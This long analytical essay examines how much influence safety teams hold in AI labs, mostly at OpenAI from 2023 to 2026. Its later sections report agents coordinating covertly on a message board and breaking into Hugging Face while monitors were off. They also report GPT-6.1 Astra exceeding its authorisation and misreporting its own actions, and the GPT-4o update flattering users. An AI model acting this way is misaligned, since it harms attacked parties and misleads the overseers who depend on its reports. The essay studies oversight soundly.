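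Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. In a recording Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team that top leaders badly wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it had added responsible-AI staff elsewhere.

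In the Microsoft case, members of the team warned that an image generator could harm living artists and suggested, among other things, blocking artists' names from users' requests. Employees told Platformer that the company released the tool in test countries without doing this, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the concerns. Even with a written warning and a known launch, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the team achieved.

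Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. The company said they would continue to work on responsible AI. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares Meta with Microsoft and OpenAI, attributes Meta's governance problems to the company prioritising deployment.

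Moving ethics staff into product groups could give them an earlier say in design, which many interviewees had wanted. It also puts them under managers who are responsible for launch dates. Nobody appears to have compared these companies' products before and after the moves, so it is hard to say which effect was larger. The layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft also included many other employees, so a cut to an ethics team in those years does not necessarily mean that leaders had turned against its work.

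### Pay, promotion and publishing in AI labs

No AI lab seems to publish promotion rates for its safety staff, as GAO has for drone pilots. Job titles don't help much either, because labs tend to use a few broad ones, such as research scientist, research engineer or member of technical staff. A shared title may make it easier to move between teams, but it also hides which kinds of work lead to promotion.

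The available pay figures do not allow a fair comparison between safety posts and other research posts. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to oversee its work on dangerous AI abilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. METR, a non-profit that tests the labs' models, was offering up to $503,000 in August 2026 and still could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Both figures come from job offers.

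The figures for star researchers are larger and less reliable. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an opinion piece by a venture capitalist, mentions packages of $5 million or more a year. In 2025, Meta was reported to have offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) recounts that a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed the offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives that figure as the company's monthly cost per employee, across every kind of job. Safety researchers at the leading labs are clearly well paid by ordinary standards, but it is not known whether they earn less than equally able colleagues who make models more capable.

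Researchers also change employers quickly. 宁明亮Seerning cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, but Anthropic's research staff had also grown by about 150 percent. If that growth took place within a year, at least 60 percent of the researchers were new, which would explain the short median even without rapid turnover. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had been with their organisations for more than five years on average.

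Because labs are growing so fast, someone who joins one early may be among its senior people within three years, whereas a naval aviator had to wait decades to become an admiral. But a sponsor may also leave within those three years.

Some people have moved between safety work and other research. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Lilian Weng held posts at OpenAI including head of applied AI research, head of safety systems, and vice-president of research and safety before she left in November 2024. The two kinds of work often overlap. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and became a standard step in building chatbots. Someone with that experience can join a product group without changing fields. However, these are individual cases, and nobody has published figures on how often people move in each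 direction.

Other safety researchers have changed labs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers move to Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work. Anthropic was founded by senior researchers who left OpenAI over its approach to safety. They probably reached the top faster by starting a company than they would have by waiting for promotion, but *Pathways to AGI* argues that Anthropic's success also sped up the commercial race they had partly hoped to slow.

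Being able to leave gives researchers bargaining power that has little to do with rank. Brookings argues that labs must listen to their technical staff because so few people can build the best models, though it concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their companies. Safety staff share this power if a rival lab wants to hire them or if the people who build the models take their side. A tester whose skills only one employer needs has much less of it.

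Limits on publishing may weaken safety researchers' position, because papers help them earn a reputation and find their next job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

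These are anecdotes from former employees of one company. Companies also limit the publication of research that makes models stronger, for commercial reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a press report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep its lead over competitors. So safety researchers may still find it easier to publish than colleagues who work on training methods, except when the safety results embarrass the company.

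## OpenAI from 2023 to 2025: promised computing power, a reversed dismissal and disbanded teams

Much of what outsiders know about safety teams in AI labs comes from OpenAI, because its staff have resigned in public, talked to reporters and testified in court. Staff who won their arguments had less reason to do so, so the public record probably makes the company look worse than it was. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's safety staff had several of the advantages that had helped Moffett and Rickover, though never all of them at once.

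### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave it four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply that system's work, so computing power was its main need.

Few safety teams have started with higher status than OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its heads were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led its alignment research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and urged successful machine learning researchers to switch to alignment. In Rosen's terms, the team had a respected sponsor and something like a theory of victory.

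OpenAI also promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, so the pledged share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more. The pledge was to the problem, not to this team alone, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

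The promise was just as vague about timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody told it how the 20 percent would be counted over the four years. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it at the end. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and spread the promised 20 evenly over four years. The researchers would get five units a year, which would be 2.5 percent of the total if the company was using 200 a year by 2025.

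About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent. It got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reviewed every quarter, and leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

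Most researchers in an AI lab probably want more chips than they get, and nobody has published how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. The company may not strictly have broken its promise, since it could have meant to provide most of the computing power later, but such a vague promise gave the team little to bargain with.

Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever announced he was leaving. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". CNN (2024) reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Their work would become part of the company's broader research, according to Goldman (2024).

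Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. That is a defensible view of safety research, and it could explain the refusals even if OpenAI's leaders cared about safety. But ten months earlier OpenAI had publicly committed to research on making much more powerful models safe, and the team had no way to enforce that commitment.

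Sutskever's standing seems to have mattered. As a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he never came back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said the shortage then got worse. If they are right, Sutskever had been getting the team part of what it needed until he lost his own standing. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that even a co-founder couldn't get the team enough computing power.

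On either account, the Superalignment team did not control the computing power OpenAI had promised it. By contrast, Moffett's bureau had its own funds, and Congress made the Pentagon's services hand over the special operations budget. OpenAI's managers could use the next quarterly review to cut anything the company had given the team.

Departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was changing the paperwork. Until then, former safety staff who knew about refused requests had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

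Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned after losing trust in its leaders. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he estimated that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person, down from about 30. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety.

### A dismissal that lasted less than a week

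OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, which no safety team can do. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Fortune, 2023).

Most of the staff sided with Altman. About 500 employees signed the first version of a letter telling the directors to resign, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Silicon Republic, 2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

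The signatories threatened to join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, which had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Some investors were considering legal action. Sutskever apologised and signed the letter. On Tuesday OpenAI decided to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The 97 percent figure probably overstates how many employees felt strongly. Signing carried little risk while Microsoft's offer was open, and anyone who refused would have stood out once most colleagues had signed. Many employees also had shares that would have lost value if the company fell apart. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is impossible to know how many would have left. But the directors could hardly have run OpenAI if even half the signers had left.

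The safety staff did not all support the board either. Only 23 employees did not sign, so if Kokotajlo's estimate of about 30 AGI safety staff is roughly right for that time, some of them must have signed, even if all 23 worked on safety.

The dismissal met several of Neustadt's conditions for an order that people readily obey. The order was clear, everyone knew about it, and the directors had the legal right to give it. But they did not control what they needed to make it work. Employees could leave together for a company with plenty of money and chips, whereas admirals who disliked Rickover could not move to another navy. The directors also had no successor the staff would accept, and they named two interim chief executives in three days.

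The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They had moved fast, without telling important stakeholders in advance, and had not expected to destabilise the company. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, so this one failure does not prove that formal authority is useless without the staff's support.

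People involved disagree about whether the dismissal was about safety. WilmerHale found that it arose from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman's behaviour did not help the company towards any large aim, including safe AGI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner complained that Altman resisted the board's oversight, and that Altman denied being dishonest.

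These accounts are compatible. The directors may have had no objection to any particular product and still decided that they could not oversee a chief executive they didn't trust. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can enforce its authority than about whether a safety team can stop a release.

Sutskever told the court that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to CTech. He also had a lot of money at stake, as his holdings were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. But he presumably knew his shares were valuable when he voted to dismiss Altman.

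### Preparedness and AGI Readiness in 2024

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2024, less than a year after the team began, OpenAI moved the team's first head, MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning. The company said he would continue to contribute to safety. Reasoning was about to become one of OpenAI's most important research areas, so the move could have been good for his career, but the team had to start again with a new leader. OpenAI later disputed a report that it had disbanded the team in 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

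In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for increasingly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving after more than six years at OpenAI. He had risen from research scientist to head of policy research and then to senior adviser to the executives and the board.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but the limits had become too much for him. He also thought people would have more confidence in his views on AI policy if he did not work for an AI company, and he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

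He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree and that being unready now was different from being off course. He did not describe his departure as a protest. He called his post essentially his dream job and thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should consider it.

Brundage had unusually good access to top leaders, but an adviser cannot make them act, and he didn't say which of his recommendations they had adopted. His teams had more visible success with routine work. By his account, they started OpenAI's programme in which outsiders attack its models to find faults, and drove the first several system cards, the public documents describing a model's safety tests. Brundage was describing his own teams' achievements, and the company might have adopted both practices anyway. Still, they had become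 part of launching a model, and OpenAI was still following them in 2025 without anyone from AGI Readiness running the company.

The AGI Readiness team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members went to various teams, and some of their projects went to a new group called Mission Alignment. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in 2026 that OpenAI gave members the chance to find other jobs inside the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. Her case goes further than Rosen's concern that specialists must leave their specialty to be promoted, since she would have had to leave hers even to stay at the same level.

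Campbell also told the court that she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return, because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Brundage was more positive in 2024, calling recent additions to the board steps in the right direction for safety and security culture, though he may have meant directors appointed later.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI hurried the launch of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days for safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and could reinforce their doubts or anger, which researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days.

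Outsiders can follow one launch decision in some detail, which is unusual. OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also covered it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH did best. The company had the following results before it launched HH.

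| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests of ability and behaviour on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | HH was among the best-scoring versions |
| Trial with a small number of users | They preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | The launch process did not include one |

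Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI said that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI described, though a discussion among colleagues is not a formal objection to a launch.

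OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. They launched it on 25 April, and a week later the company said this was "the wrong call".

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. It adds that odd models are common and can be very hard to diagnose. Nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI could have made the decision easier by testing for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI's own researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

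Model Behavior's main job was to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to, so it was not strictly a safety team. It had helped make a somewhat robotic chatbot warm. Its testers also lacked formal authority, because the OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered other harms.

Rosen's theory may describe the product staff at OpenAI better than the safety staff. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022 to help develop commercial products. In early 2023 the company began to track how often people used ChatGPT, and he recalled researchers asking why that would matter. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned was an important measure of success, and that year, at 30, Turley became head of ChatGPT. People with his background had a quick route to the top and brought their own idea of success. However, ChatGPT's commercial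 success could easily explain both his promotion and the importance of usage measures.

Users' complaints got OpenAI to act within two days, which the testers had failed to do. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gave the model, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version. This removed only the most obvious part of the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Altman effectively acknowledged this when he wrote that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

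OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. These problems could block a launch on testers' judgement alone, even when trials with users looked good. In principle, this gave testers' objections much more force, but the company did not say who would make the final decision.

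ChatGPT did become safer later that year. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said colleagues told him how much the work mattered and offered to help after he gave an internal talk in June on protecting vulnerable users. His team's status may have risen, but OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to act, including the five wrongful-death lawsuits it faced by November.

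Before the update, OpenAI's safety researchers and MIT had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use the chatbot more, but the finding was awkward for a company that measured success partly by how often users came back. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

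In October 2025 OpenAI also prepared to reverse an older restriction by allowing adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In 2020 some of its policy researchers had worried about people becoming emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Altman said in October 2025 that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotic conversations might affect users' well-being.

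## OpenAI in 2026: safety placed under research, and a release stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president who also helped to run research, and its head of safety systems left. Eleven weeks later the company cancelled the release of a new model because it had done badly in safety tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a safety team's influence depended mainly on its status and independence. But a lot else happened at OpenAI that summer, and the order of events affects how to interpret the cancellation.

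| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI closes its Mission Alignment team |
| 10 July | News breaks that the head of safety systems is leaving and that safety will join research |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says an upcoming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
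| 9 September | The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joins the board's safety committee |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### New managers for the safety teams

Mission Alignment took over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects in 2024. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, the team's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The role may give him access to top leaders, as Brundage had, but it gives him no obvious say over releases.

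The July change was much bigger. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Heidecke had risen quickly through safety work, joining OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and getting the top safety job in 2024, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

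Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. The separate reporting line that ended in July may therefore never have been very independent.

It isn't obvious that the safety teams lost status either. Putting a research executive above them resembles the arrangement at NASA, where the people responsible for the shuttle's schedule also funded its safety checks. But Glaese worked on alignment at Google DeepMind before she joined OpenAI, and giving someone from safety work a share in running research is roughly what Rosen meant by a promotion path. The test would be a dispute in which researchers wanted something that safety staff opposed, and outsiders have no record of how Glaese has handled one.

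In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin points out that the two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because in both, senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these people all reported to Jain, whom its spokesperson now called "our head of safety".

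OpenAI's reply did not mention a head of Preparedness, although the company had advertised that post the previous December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with Californian and European law, lists the head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. If the post no longer exists, safety specialists at OpenAI have one fewer senior job to aim for. The subject leads might still have more influence over the researchers they work with than a separate team had.

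### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Most of the mistakes that allowed the break-in were made before the reorganisation, so it cannot have caused them.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructs the events, partly from OpenAI's own technical account. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from each other and from the internet. From 12 May, they left messages for one another on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping the test "was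 not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the attack. The company normally used automated monitors to check the reasoning that models write out as they work for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. Heidecke had announced his departure days before the attack, so the change of managers could have slowed OpenAI's response, but it did not cause the earlier mistakes.

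OpenAI gave up time and computing power in its response. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

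OpenAI required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its more capable models with tools. It estimated that the monitors would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the models they monitored. The Superalignment team had once been promised 20 percent of a different total, but had to ask for chips every quarter. The computing power for monitoring is more secure, because researchers are not supposed to start a run without the monitors.

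OpenAI also changed the burden of proof for stopping work. When the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff in safety, security and research. OpenAI expects these staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. During *Columbia*'s last flight, by contrast, NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before managers would act.

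Research leaders publicly supported the stricter approach. Glaese presented the new requirements to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", a phrase OpenAI then repeated in its policy proposals. In Rosen's terms, people outside the safety teams had adopted part of those teams' theory of victory. But they did so just after the company's agents had attacked somebody, so it is hard to give the safety teams much of the credit.

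### The cancelled model

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

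OpenAI nevertheless released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. This did not necessarily break its rules, since its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to reduce the risks of such a model sufficiently, not to abandon it. But Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had never written down which safeguards a Critical model would need, and so had to improvise them.

By contrast, OpenAI dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations of a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model would do without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and the company confirmed it the same day. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

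Jain said GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back. These are serious faults in a model meant to work unsupervised, because a user who isn't watching has to rely on its report.

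This is unusually good evidence of influence for an AI lab, because it includes an original plan, a finding by the safety staff, a changed plan and a named official's explanation of the change. But nobody has said publicly who first proposed dropping the model, whether anybody argued for releasing it, or who made the final decision. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper reported it, so it could have quietly dropped other models before.

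OpenAI probably gave up little by making the cancellation. Its customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra, and they waited perhaps a month or so longer for an upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, which arrived in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Cancelling GPT-6 Astra itself would have been a much greater sacrifice, and OpenAI had chosen to release that model despite its rating.

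### Three dismissals

Three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed another Wall Street Journal report: OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

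The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and according to the letter he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The company answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

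Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. OpenAI had good reasons to guard information about models that could hack well-protected systems. The three researchers feared that how the company talked about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Less open disagreement could weaken the safety teams even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because managers can act on bad test results only if somebody is willing to report them.

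The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of such a programme with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on discussions with employees, disputes and publication. These rules cover some of the matters that *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (EconoTimes, 2026) identified as the source of the conflict. The researchers got much of what they asked for, although OpenAI had already promised it and they had lost their jobs.

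David Robinson, another employee, also resigned in October, with an essay in The Atlantic.

### What the board's safety committee can do

OpenAI's safety staff cannot veto a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's top leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and has gradually gained the power to overrule them.

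The committee began in May 2024 with a much weaker role, making recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four original leaders. By February 2025, OpenAI described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

The committee's present powers rest on agreements with two state governments. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI, on certain conditions, to reorganise its business as a company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings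 and receives the information its directors get. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays the company could easily accept.

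The committee may not have enough people to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anybody to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The Pentagon official who supervises special operations similarly had a strong legal mandate but very few staff. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

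On 9 September OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an experienced alignment researcher, to the committee, according to Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's AI testing body. The OpenAI Foundation made him a full member of its board and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He will keep his government post but recuse himself there from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

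Christiano may be an uncomfortable choice for the company. Jordan News reports in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) that he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control to an acceptable level. Campbell had complained that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked safety experience, a criticism that would not apply to Christiano.

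His career only partly fits Rosen's account. He can now help stop a release, but he gained that authority by leaving OpenAI for five years, not by rising through it. The attorneys general may have helped by requiring the foundation to have, by late October 2026, at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. Before September it had only one, Kolter. A researcher now at OpenAI might reasonably conclude that the way to gain authority over the company is to resign and build a reputation elsewhere.

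### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1

The committee could have forced OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1, but there is no public evidence that it did. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object. Christiano had been a member for only 19 days, so his arrival probably mattered less than the committee's existing powers. Records of what the committee asked about GPT-6.1, and when, would largely settle whether it influenced the decision. The attorneys general require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and critics have asked the company to use it to explain when the committee has stopped or delayed a model.

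Jain's personal standing is a less likely explanation, because she had been in charge for only eleven weeks and had started as a temporary replacement. She explained the decision to the press, which suggests that OpenAI wanted people to see its safety head as responsible for it, but doesn't show that she made it. Her standing would be a much more likely explanation if messages or testimony showed that she had recommended cancelling the model while product leaders wanted to release it.

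Merging safety with research may have helped by bringing safety staff closer to the people who train models. In August OpenAI said it would apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Under such a system, a safety finding could change a model while researchers were still building it. In April 2025, by contrast, the GPT-4o update was nearly ready to launch when testers told OpenAI that the model seemed slightly off.

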